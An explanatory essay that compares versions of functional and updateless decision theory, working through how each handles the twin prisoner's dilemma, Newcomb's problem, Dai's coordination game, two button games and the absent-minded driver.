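# Where functional and updateless decision theory disagree about games

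## The two theories and their versions

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are closely related theories of what an agent should do, given what it believes and wants. The main decision theories agree about ordinary choices but disagree when someone else copies or predicts the agent's reasoning. Under both FDT and UDT, the agent in those cases should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a distant copy of the agent.

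Wei Dai published the first version of UDT in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, set out FDT in a 2017 paper. Many readers treat the two as one theory, which works for the standard puzzles but not for certain games. Which games these are depends on the versions being compared, because Dai revised UDT within a year, and Yudkowsky and Soares published one form of FDT while saying they preferred another.

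### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a rational agent maximises expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility by the probability that the outcome would occur if it took that action, then adds up the results. The dispute is over how to interpret that "if". Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what its action would physically cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken.

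Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, introduce their own theory with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and its twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, and neither can influence the other. (A dollar here stands for one unit of utility.)

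An agent that follows CDT defects. If it thinks its twin will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. An agent that follows EDT cooperates, because its cooperation would be excellent evidence that the twin had cooperated too.

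The FDT agent also cooperates, but on different grounds. Since both prisoners follow the same line of reasoning, it considers which choice that reasoning should lead to. The agent gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and it doesn't consider the outcomes in which only one defects. A UDT agent reaches the same answer by asking what would happen if its program returned "cooperate" on the information it now has. Its twin runs the same program on the same information, so it would also return "cooperate".

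Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins subjunctive dependence. It holds between two physical processes that compute the same function, so that both would behave differently if the function's output were different. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, yet it would be odd to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336.

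*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) states the same dilemma and specifies that the twin has the same state of knowledge as the agent. The agent and the twin therefore run the same program on the same information, so there is only one output to choose. Every version of FDT and UDT described below leads to cooperation here, so the twin prisoner's dilemma cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires copies that see different things, or players that are not quite copies.

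### UDT1: the best output for the input received

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string X, called the observation or input, which contains all its memories and sensory data at the time it decides. It must choose an output string Y.

Dai begins with the consequences of that choice for other computations. If S returns Y on input X, then any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and one can work out what the program does next. Some programs never call S but contain a different subroutine that always gives the same output, so the choice of Y also determines what they do. Another subroutine might return only the first bit of S's output, and the choice of Y would determine that bit.

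Physical consequences come in through one further step. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine somewhere inside it. A description of a decision problem in this form is a world program. The agent may be unsure which program describes its world, so it starts with a whole list of them and a utility function over the ways in which they might run. Tyrrell McAllister, in a short note that restates Dai's theory more exactly, gives the rule as a formula. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, slightly simplified, the expected utility of returning Y on input X is

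EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over every E.

Each E is a sequence of execution histories, one for each world program on the list, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. An agent using UDT1 computes the sum for every possible output and returns the output with the highest sum.

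Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition", the part of the agent that estimates what follows from the agent's own output. Nearly all the difficulty with copies and predictors is in making that estimate. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the world program calls S twice with the same X and pays out according to the two results. When the agent supposes that S returns "cooperate", a sensible M gives probability 1 to the history in which both calls return "cooperate". The agent then compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. Dai assumes such an M without explaining how an agent could come by it, and lists the handling of uncertainty about mathematical facts as an open problem.

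UDT1's formula uses the input X only to identify the calls to S whose result the agent is now choosing. The agent does not update its probabilities on X, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would rule out every world in which X does not occur and rescale the probabilities of the rest. A world program that never calls S with X, and does not depend on the result in any other way, contributes the same amount to the total for every Y, so the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero.

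A UDT1 agent can still learn. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The world program calls S with the history of draws so far. To get the best average score over all possible orders of drawing, S should return the share of red balls among those that remain, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would give the same probabilities, but the agent arrives at them by choosing the answer to each history that maximizes this average score.

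### UDT1.1: the best policy, then the action

In February 2010 Dai changed the theory, after finding a case in which two copies receive different inputs and ought to give different outputs. The revised theory, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a policy: a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. McAllister writes a policy as a function f from inputs to outputs, and the formula becomes

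EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over every E.

M(f, E) is now the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent carried out the whole mapping f. The agent finds the mapping with the highest expected utility, f∗, and returns f∗(X) when it receives input X.

UDT1.1 makes only a small formal change to UDT1. The maximisation no longer uses the input X, which the agent needs only at the end, to look up its action. McAllister points out that the agent can do the whole search before any input arrives and never calculate an expected utility again. But the search is far larger. An agent with two possible outputs and ten possible inputs compares two options under UDT1 and 1,024 under UDT1.1.

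### Published FDT and policy FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares build FDT as a modification of causal decision theory, and their formula looks quite different from Dai's. They use the graphical method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An agent's model of the world has a probability distribution P over a set of variables and a graph G whose arrows show which variables depend on which. To work out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, the agent applies an operation called "do", which sets the variable to that value, recomputes every variable that can be reached from it along the arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged.

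A CDT agent with observation x applies this operation to the variable for its physical act. It picks the action a that maximises

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x),

where E stands for the expected value and V for utility. An FDT agent applies the operation to a variable that stands for the output of its own decision procedure. This is the paper's equation (4), in which the agent picks the a that maximises

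E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The expression FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets names a variable in the agent's model. The agent can name this variable without knowing its value, so the definition can refer to itself without being circular.

Newcomb's problem shows the effect of this change. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. In the CDT agent's graph, no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so the closed box has the same chance of being full either way, and the agent takes both. In the FDT agent's graph, arrows run from the decision procedure's output to both the act and the prediction. If the agent sets the output to "one box", the closed box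 is full with probability 0.99 and the expected value is $990,000. If it sets the output to "two boxes", the expected value is $11,000, so it takes one box. The predictor has the same role as the twin, since she predicts by modelling the same decision procedure.

The observation x also appears in a different place in the two expressions. A CDT agent conditions on x, dropping every possibility in which it would have seen something else. An FDT agent uses x to pick out the variable on which it intervenes, without changing its probabilities. If it had seen y, it would have intervened on FDT(P, G, y). The input X has nearly the same role in UDT1, where it marks the calls to S that the agent is choosing for.

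FDT takes its graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator that makes a logical sentence true and adjusts all other beliefs to fit, then concede that they do not know how to define one. A function has only one output on a given input, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a fixed computation had an output other than its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore require the agent to already have a graph showing what depends on its decision procedure. They call working out such a graph from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Until somebody solves it, an FDT verdict on a case is only as reliable as the graph its author drew. The same is true of UDT, with M in place of the graph.

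The version described so far, best called published FDT, selects one action for the observation actually received. In the paper's seventh footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a different formalisation, in which agents consider policies instead of actions. They add that this "makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in any that the paper discusses. Most readers would take the published equation as the definition of FDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares set it aside for some multi-agent problems.

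The paper has no equation for the preferred version, policy FDT. The LessWrong user riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, assembled one from the paper's notation. Carried over to the "do" notation, it has the agent find the policy π that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π))

and then take the action π(x). The original formula had the observation x inside the intervention as well. Years later, after a reader queried the notation, riceissa concluded that it probably does not belong there, since an agent need not know what it has seen in order to consider a whole policy. On that reading policy FDT has the same two steps as UDT1.1: choose the policy without the observation, then look up the action.

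### Three choices

These versions differ mostly in three choices. Two of them, action or policy and updateless or updateful, are also headings in riceissa's comparison.

Agents using UDT1 or published FDT select actions, while agents using UDT1.1 or policy FDT select policies. The difference is visible in what the agent maximises over in each version's formula.

An updateless agent evaluates its options by its prior, the probabilities it held before it received any observation in the problem, while an updateful agent uses beliefs conditioned on what it has observed. All four versions are updateless, though this can be hard to see from the notation. As riceissa remarks, UDT1's M still takes X as an argument, and one needs Dai's explanation to see that the agent does not update on it. The anonymous LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* shows the lack of updating more quickly by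 starting from EDT's formula, which conditions on both the action and the observation, and dropping the observation.

The remaining choice is about dependence, or how the agent should work out what else would be different if its procedure gave a certain output. The comparison by riceissa labels every version of FDT and UDT "logical" because each has the agent suppose something about the output of a computation, but this label doesn't specify how to reason from that supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares use the causal style, with an intervention on a graph. Dai prefers the evidential style, in which the agent treats "S returns Y on X" as a statement that might be true and conditions on it, as it would on any other news. An everyday case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the two styles can give different answers. Somebody must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. On the news that she took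 the $1, one would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. If one imagines intervening so that she takes the $1, she ends up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100.

In a comment under riceissa's post, Dai preferred conditioning because it seemed simpler and more elegant. Dai knew of no compelling argument for the causal style but was glad for others to explore it. Dai also explained that the condition has to be a logical statement about source code because a formula that conditions on "I make this decision" needs some account of what "I" refers to. The statement that a certain program returns a certain output needs no such account, but the agent must then be able to hold probabilities about what programs return.

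This third choice divides the theories less cleanly than the other two divide the versions. McAllister's formula does not require M to be calculated by conditioning. He defines M as the probability of what would happen if the algorithm were to return Y, which could also be calculated by intervening on a graph. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version of FDT, and say that they left it out only because nobody has defined the conditional probabilities it would need. In another footnote they allow that some who accept the theory do not fully endorse the paper's equations. So "UDT is evidential and FDT is causal" accurately describes what Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares have favoured, but this difference is not part of either theory's definition in the way that the choice between actions and policies separates UDT1 from UDT1.1.

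UDT1 and published FDT differ in only one of these choices, how they treat dependence, and so do UDT1.1 and policy FDT. In 2019, riceissa wrote that UDT1 and published FDT seemed to give the same decisions, and asked for examples of any problem where they did not.

### What the names cover

The complicated history of the names partly explains why people disagree about whether these are two theories. Yudkowsky had been working since before 2009 on timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent also decides as if it were fixing the output of an abstract computation. Dai wrote the first UDT post partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish the details of TDT soon, and put it together from ideas then being discussed on the forum. Unlike a UDT agent, a TDT agent conditions on what it has observed before it calculates expected utility.

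FDT came later. Soares and Levinstein call it a generalisation of Dai's UDT and a successor to Yudkowsky's TDT. *New paper* (2017), the MIRI blog post that announced their article, adds that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". It also notes that people had come to use "UDT" for many different ideas: Dai's original proposal, UDT1.1, and several approaches based on formal proofs, which MIRI's staff regarded as useful toy models and not as theories to live by. FDT was to be an umbrella term for much, but not all, of the common ground among these ideas, with fewer philosophical commitments and an easier explanation for newcomers. On this usage FDT is a new name for a cluster of UDT-like theories that includes UDT itself, so it makes little sense to ask where the two disagree.

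FDT never quite became an umbrella term for the whole family of theories. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Timeless Decision Theory*, which Abram Demski, a researcher on these theories, last edited in February 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares invited Dai to co-author the FDT paper and hoped he would approve it as a fair statement of the spirit of UDT. But the paper took on a good deal of causal decision theory, treating the output of the decision procedure as something like a cause. Dai had meant UDT to stay much closer to EDT, and declined. The entry also describes the paper as agnostic about whether an agent should update on its observations. That may be right about the general framework, but equation (4) does not condition on x, so it is not agnostic. By the time *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, the name could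 mean either the whole family or only its causal-style branch.

Neither theory has a single agreed formal definition. Demski pointed out in a comment on riceissa's comparison that labels such as FDT and UDT "do not specify formalism", and that one can state the same decision problem as a game tree, a causal graph, a program or a set of logical sentences, with different results. MIRI staff wrote in 2017 that no model of decision theory was yet entirely satisfactory, and people are still proposing new ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a framework for agents that learn alongside other agents, and says that it captures some of FDT's core intuitions without logical counterfactuals. The agent in this framework conditions on its own action, as in evidential decision theory. By the rough division above, that would put the framework nearer to Dai than to Yudkowsky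 and Soares, though the paper compares it with FDT.

A claim that FDT and UDT disagree about a game therefore means little unless it specifies the versions. The most natural comparison is between the equation in the FDT paper and the latest numbered version in McAllister's note, UDT1.1. These differ in both what the agent chooses and how it evaluates its options, since published FDT picks an action by intervening on a graph, while UDT1.1 picks a policy using M. If they play a game differently, this comparison alone is not enough to tell which difference is responsible. Finding out requires adding UDT1 or policy FDT to the comparison, so that only one thing changes at a time.

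## Copies that must choose different actions

The game that led Dai to revise UDT has two copies that receive different information and win only if they act differently.

### Dai's coordination game

Dai restates the game in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a post that collects some of Dai's old mailing-list messages. Omega, a powerful and truthful being often used in these puzzles, copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options, and neither gets anything if they choose the same one. The copies run the same program and have the same preferences, so each values success at the full $20.

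Consider the copy with number 1. Under UDT1 it compares "S returns A on input 1" with "S returns B on input 1". Which is better depends on what S returns on input 2. If q is the probability that the other copy chooses A, then

EU(A) = 20(1 − q) and EU(B) = 20q.

Nothing in the problem favours one letter over the other, so the natural value of q is 1/2 and each option is worth $10. The agent needs a tie-breaking rule, and a simple one is to take the option that comes first in the alphabet. The copy with number 2 faces the same tie and applies the same rule, so both choose A and earn nothing.

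If the copies are assumed to act alike, each option leads to matching choices and is worth $0, so the options are still tied. Predicting how copy 2 will break the tie doesn't help copy 1 either. If copy 1 works out that copy 2 will choose A, it should switch to B, but copy 2 can work out the same thing about copy 1 and switch as well. If each copy tossed a coin, they would choose different actions half the time, for an average of $10 between them.

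A UDT1.1 agent compares four policies instead of two actions. "Always A" and "always B" earn nothing, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each earn $20. The best two policies tie, but this tie is between complete plans, so both copies can safely break it in the same way. If they use alphabetical order, each copy selects "A on 1, B on 2" and only then uses its number to look up its action. Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they earn the $20.

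Published FDT and policy FDT differ in the same way as UDT1 and UDT1.1. Under published FDT, copy 1 intervenes on the variable for its procedure's output on input 1. Unless the graph has an arrow from that variable to the one for the output on input 2, the other copy's choice keeps its prior probability and the calculation is the same as UDT1's. A policy FDT agent sets both outputs at once and earns the $20. This game therefore separates UDT1.1 from the equation in the FDT paper, but it separates UDT1.1 from UDT1 in exactly the same way, because both UDT1 and the published equation choose a single action.

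Dai had not expected the two procedures to differ. The UDT1.1 post opens by explaining why, in a passage Dai quotes in a comment under *UDT1.01*, a later post on the theory's history. In examples, Dai had often described UDT1 as finding the best function from inputs to outputs, although its definition only optimised the output for one input. Dai had assumed that the best function would somehow emerge from the separate choices, because UDT1 accounts for the logical correlations between different instances of itself. Those correlations don't help in the coordination game, because the copies need to choose different actions.

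### A defence of UDT1

McAllister argued in a LessWrong discussion that UDT1 could handle the game without any repair. The definition in McAllister's note requires little more of the mathematical intuition M than that its probabilities add up to 1. He therefore looked for an M that would make the agent win, and found this one:

| Input received | Prediction if the agent returns A | Prediction if the agent returns B |
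|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B: $20 | Both take B: $0 |
| 2 | Both take A: $0 | Copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B: $20 |

An agent with this M returns A on input 1 and B on input 2, so the copies win. The agent follows the UDT1 formula exactly and never considers a whole policy.

Vladimir Nesov, another early contributor to these theories, thought this was cheating because McAllister had decided what the copies should do and then given them an M that already contained the answer. One could use the same method to "prove" that a UDT1 agent makes the best or the worst choice in any problem.

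McAllister replied that he was giving an existence proof and had never claimed to explain where M comes from. But he also tried to show that some fairly general conditions on M lead to a winning agent, without anyone deciding beforehand what the agent should do. M should be certain, giving probability 1 to a single history for each input and output. It should be accurate, so that an agent that expects $20 from its choice gets $20. It should also be right about the choices the agent does not make. If someone changed the program's output on one input but not on the other, the result should match what M had predicted for that change.

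He went through the possible tables case by case and found that only two meet all the conditions: the one above and its mirror image, in which copy 1 takes B and copy 2 takes A. The copies win under both tables because, under these conditions, each copy is certain of what the other will do, is right about it, and treats it as fixed, so it always picks the letter the other copy doesn't.

The belief that the copies will act alike, which helps the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, is inconsistent with the conditions here. Suppose copy 1 holds this belief. Copy 1 then expects $0 from either option and breaks the tie in favour of A. Copy 2 must correctly predict this, so it takes B and they win $20. This violates the accuracy condition, because copy 1 expected $0.

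Nesov asked which of the two remaining tables the agent would have, and argued that M should be uncertain between them if there is no reason to prefer either. McAllister answered that whoever builds the agent could add an alphabetical tie-break, as UDT1.1 also requires. But Nesov saw M as a general algorithm, not something a builder fills in for each problem. It examines the world program and estimates, in whatever computing time it has, how plausible each history is given a certain output. M could be certain only if it had deduced the outcome, and Nesov did not see how anyone could deduce it from the statement of the game. He allowed that M might have information that slightly favored one table, perhaps by enough to settle the matter.

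McAllister is right that the definition of UDT1 permits a winning agent, but Nesov's objection seems decisive about what UDT1 recommends, because a theory that permits any M permits any choice. The tie-break also works by selecting a table that covers both inputs at once, which amounts to selecting a policy, so the builder does what UDT1.1 would have the agent do. McAllister himself was not optimistic that the same conditions would be enough in general, and he thought it quite possible that they would exclude every winning agent in some other game.

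### The appeal of a local solution

Nesov had reservations about the policy solution as well. It works because a single agent existed before the copying, and that agent's choice of policy controls both copies. It is much less clear how a copy that has seen "1" could control a copy that has seen "2". And in most two-player games the other player was never a copy. One can pose the same coordination problem for two agents with nothing in common, and would expect it to have a solution. Nesov therefore suspected that the copies also had some local solution that did not depend on deciding in advance, though he did not have one. Dai had likewise called the policy fix straightforward only for agents that already share their source code and preferences.

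A local solution would also be more practical because, as *UDT1.01* points out, the number of policies grows double-exponentially with the length of the problem. Suppose an agent receives a series of yes-or-no observations and chooses between two actions after every history of fewer than ten observations. There are 1,023 such histories, so the agent has 2^1023 policies to compare.

In a 2011 message, Dai tried a different approach, called UDT2. A UDT2 agent chooses a program to turn itself into, and how long to think before doing so. In the coordination game, both copies could turn into the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". The copies then need to choose the same program instead of different actions, so it helps that they reason alike.

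The solution still requires M to treat one copy's choice of program as positively correlated with the other's, which Dai thought was reasonable to assume. The agent would not need a built-in instruction to ignore its input until the end, and Dai hoped this would make UDT2 a better starting point for bargaining problems. But Dai was "not very happy" with the idea when reposting the message.

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, proposed a solution that does not require the players to be copies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev observed that when all players have the same utility function, the joint plan with the highest expected utility is always an equilibrium, because nobody could gain by departing from it. A player can therefore follow the simplest such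 plan and expect other rational players to do the same, without proving anything detailed about how their minds work. With a rule for breaking ties, this solves Dai's game, but it does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently. Slepnev was "very unsure" about the idea. A reader had pointed out that following the plan may not be best if the other players have settled on something else.

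### The two button games

A commenter on Slepnev's post objected that players who each aim for a Nash equilibrium can end up in a poor one, and likened such players to UDT1 rather than UDT1.1. The commenter saw choosing a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does, as a way to select the best equilibrium when a game has several. Slepnev thought that UDT1.1 did something else, and posed two games to show the difference. In both games, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, and each has two buttons numbered 1 and 2.

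In the matching game, Alice and Bob each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, since neither player would gain by switching alone. Solving the game means choosing between them, which Slepnev held UDT1 can do. If Alice and Bob run the same program on the same input, they press the same button, so the agent only has to compare $100 with $200 and does not need UDT1.1.

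In the obedience game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press. The two instructions may be the same or different. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither obeys, they get nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so the players don't have to select among equilibria. Slepnev still held that UDT1 cannot solve this game and that UDT1.1 can. He concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable, and that selecting among them is a separate problem.

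The commenter doubted both parts of this. In the matching game, UDT1 succeeds only under an assumption about how Alice's and Bob's actions correlate, and it has no mechanism that would reliably lead it to believe in such correlations. (For example, if Alice knows she is Alice and Bob knows he is Bob, they have different inputs, and the UDT1 formula no longer guarantees that they press the same button.) The commenter also could not see why the obedience game was hard, since obeying is better unless the agent thinks its own obedience makes the other player less likely to obey.

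### Proofs and probabilities

They turned out to be using different versions of UDT1. The commenter was thinking of an agent that estimates probabilities, as Dai's M does, and Slepnev of one that looks for proofs. Slepnev preferred the proof-based version because it separates what people know about the theories from what they hope a good M would do.

In Slepnev's version, a UDT1 agent that receives the input X searches for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that receive X take this action, I will get this much utility". In the obedience game, a player instructed to "press 1" would like to prove that the payoff is $500 if everyone with that instruction complies. There is no easy way to prove this, because the payoff also depends on the other player, who may have been instructed to "press 2", and the supposition leaves open what that player does. The agent therefore cannot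 assign a definite utility to either button.

A proof-based UDT1.1 agent searches for statements about whole mappings instead. It can prove that if all its instances obey their instructions, the payoff is $500, however the experimenter picks those instructions. Other mappings do worse. For instance, if the experimenter picks each instruction by a separate fair coin toss, two players who always press button 1 will win $175 each on average, and two who always disobey will win nothing. The agent chooses the mapping that obeys, then looks up its own instruction to see which button to press.

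Published FDT solves the obedience game without considering policies. Suppose that the players have different instructions and that the agent's graph treats the outputs of its procedure on these two inputs as independent. When the agent intervenes on one of them, the other player still obeys with some fixed probability p. The expected payoffs are

obey: 500p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 400p

disobey: 100p

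Obeying is better by 100 + 300p, which is positive for any p. If the players have the same instruction, one variable determines what both do, and the agent compares $500 for obeying with nothing for disobeying. It therefore obeys in either case, and so does a UDT1 agent whose M makes the same assumptions.

The commenter's exception does not matter much. Obeying always yields at least $100 and disobeying yields at most $100, so no belief about the other player can make disobeying the better choice. An agent that assumes its copy will press the same button it does might think that its obedience would make the other player disobey. If the experimenter has given them different instructions, exactly one of them will obey whatever the agent does, so both buttons are worth $100. Any chance that the instructions are the same is then enough to favour obeying.

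This also suggests that proof-based UDT1 fails at the obedience game partly because of the kind of proof it looks for. The agent cannot easily prove an exact payoff for either button, but it can prove that obeying yields at least $100 and that disobeying yields at most $100. An agent able to act on such bounds would obey. Bounds would not help in Dai's game, because either letter may lead to $20 or to nothing. Dai's game is therefore better evidence that an agent sometimes needs to choose a whole policy.

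Slepnev suggested a variant of Dai's game in which both agents prefer one of the two winning combinations to the other. The two readings also give different results here. He argued that UDT1 still fails, because there is no obvious proof that either output leads to any particular utility. A probabilistic agent may do better. Suppose that the copies get $10 each for "A on 1, B on 2" but only $9 each for the reverse. If copy 1 thinks that copy 2 is equally likely to take either letter, the copies' expected total is $10 if copy 1 takes A and $9 if it takes B, so it takes A. By the same reasoning copy 2 takes B, and they reach the best outcome. But if copy 1 put the chance of copy 2 taking A at 53% instead of 50%, it would take B.

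Slepnev accepted that the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 might become fuzzier for agents that use a mathematical intuition, and said the only way to find out was to formalise one. His account of UDT1.1 seems right for agents that need proofs. The commenter's account fits probabilistic agents better, because they can already reach the equilibrium in the obedience game but lack a reliable way to reach the best equilibrium when there are several. *UDT1.01* similarly compares a UDT1 agent to a player who acts as if their choice were independent of everyone else's, while a UDT1.1 agent teams up with its other selves.

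### Did FDT go back to UDT1?

In the same discussion, Slepnev complained that two later theories, Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and Yudkowsky's FDT, had "mystifyingly dropped" the idea of choosing whole policies and gone "back to UDT1".

This comparison is largely correct for the equation in the FDT paper, which leaves an agent in Dai's game with the same tie as UDT1. It is less accurate if UDT1 means Slepnev's proof-based version, because published FDT solves the obedience game and proof-based UDT1 does not.

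Yudkowsky and Soares state a preference for policies, so this does not fairly describe what they believe. They explain in a later footnote that they left policies out to keep the exposition simple, because as far as they could tell the difference mattered only in dilemmas with more than one agent. The name "FDT" also has a broad use, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* as the original one, and in that sense the theory never excluded UDT1.1's method. Still, a reader who applies the paper's only FDT equation to Dai's game will get the wrong answer, and Slepnev had reason to find the omission strange.

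Elsewhere on LessWrong, a critic who had called FDT a downgrade from UDT for the same reason accepted a correction after another participant quoted the footnotes. But the critic also used three versions of one problem to dispute the claim that policies matter only when there are several agents. In the first, two people wake up in separate rooms, one red and one blue, and each must press button A or button B. They get $100 each if they press different buttons. In the second, one person wakes up with amnesia on two consecutive days, once in each room, and gets $100 for pressing a different button each day. In the third, one person wakes up once, in either room, and gets $100 if a predictor forecasts that they would have pressed the other button in the other room. The policy "A in red, B in blue" wins in all three versions, although the third involves only one person making one choice.

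Bensinger had reported that Soares knew of no case without "some sort of multi-agent coordination" in which an agent needed to choose a policy. After seeing a problem with a single agent and a predictor, a defender of the paper conceded that the footnote was wrong as written. The defender still held the weaker claim that choosing a policy matters only if the agent's instances in different situations would need to coordinate before any of them had observed anything. The person in the coloured room meets this condition, because the predictor forecasts what the same procedure would do in the other room. The weaker claim is more plausible, but it comes close to restating what a policy is for.

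Published FDT needs only a small addition to handle policies. One way is to add a variable for the agent's policy to its graph, with arrows to the variables for its output on each observation, and have the agent intervene on the policy variable. In Dai's game this variable has four possible values. The agent can use the same "do" operation that had left it with a tie to set the variable to "A on 1, B on 2", which fixes both copies' choices and earns $20.

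## When choosing action by action finds the best policy

A policy variable is easy to add to a graph, but using it can take a lot of computation because the agent has to compare every possible policy. In many problems, an agent that chooses separately for each observation finds the best policy anyway. Game theory helps identify these problems. An agent that might receive ten different observations is like a team of ten players who share the agent's utility function, each choosing the action for one observation. A UDT1.1 agent picks the whole team's plan. An agent using UDT1 or published FDT chooses for one player and must form some belief about what the other nine will do.

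### Teams with a common goal

In such a team, as Slepnev observed, the best plan is always a Nash equilibrium: no player could gain by departing from it alone. But a plan can be an equilibrium without being the best. Suppose that two copies wake up in a red room and a blue room, and each chooses A or B. Both receive the payoff in this table:

| | Blue room: A | Blue room: B |
|---|---|---|
| Red room: A | 10 | 0 |
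| Red room: B | 0 | 4 |

"A in both rooms" is the best plan, but "B in both rooms" is also an equilibrium, because a copy that switched alone would reduce the payoff from 4 to 0. If the copy in the blue room chooses A with probability q, the copy in the red room expects 10q from A and 4(1 − q) from B, so it should choose B whenever q is below 2/7. There is a third equilibrium, worth about 2.9, in which both copies choose A with probability exactly 2/7. Unlike Dai's coordination game, this game has a single best plan, so the agent has no tie to break, but it can still fail if it expects its copy to choose B.

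Slepnev proposes following the simplest plan that is best for everyone, which leads to A. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he also remarked that UDT roughly reduces to ordinary expected utility maximisation when there is one player who never forgets anything. On this view, an agent needs the full theory when there are several players, or when a single player has imperfect recall, meaning it forgets something it once knew.

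### The absent-minded driver

The standard example of imperfect recall comes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver reaches up to two intersections that look identical, and cannot remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, he exits at the second with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p². His expected utility is

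4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so the driver does best by randomising.

UDT1, UDT1.1 and published FDT all give this answer if the agent can output odds. Both intersections present the same observation, so the agent gives the same output at both, and choosing an action is the same as choosing a policy. The agent doesn't need to estimate which intersection it is at.

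A causal reasoner does need that estimate, because he treats his choice as affecting only the intersection where he is. Arbital, an explanatory website, describes the best policy as complicated to reach under causal decision theories, and says that some formulations never produce it. Suppose that the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 whenever he reaches an intersection. He is certain to reach the first and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second. If he weights each intersection by how often he expects to visit it, he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. His options are then worth

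exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The 2 in the second line is the value of arriving at the second intersection and exiting there with probability 1/3. Since the two options are equal, he has no reason to abandon his plan. For any other p they are unequal, and he would want to change his plan. But equality also gives him no reason to randomise at these odds, so he has to come to the intersection already expecting to follow them.

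A causal driver who instead always gives each intersection probability 1/2 is content only at p = 1/3, which earns 1 on average. A driver also gets p = 1/3 if he uses the correct visit weights but assumes he is choosing for both intersections at once, because he then maximises 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p). This counts the trips with two decisions twice, once in his beliefs and again when he credits his choice with both decisions.

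This may explain much of the disagreement over whether the example is a paradox. Milano and Perea report that, in most papers on the problem, the original plan is no longer optimal once the driver sees an exit and updates his beliefs. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that planning and acting involve different considerations but are consistent. The calculation above supports them, as long as the driver at an intersection counts only the choice he is making there.

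An evidential reasoner can also agree with the plan. He treats his choice as made at both intersections, so he should give each complete trip its ordinary probability, without extra weight for trips with two decisions. His expected utility is then 4p − 3p² again. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) observes that these two pairings of beliefs with decision theories generally lead to the same decisions, so nobody can infer an agent's beliefs about its location from its actions alone.

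### Taylor's result

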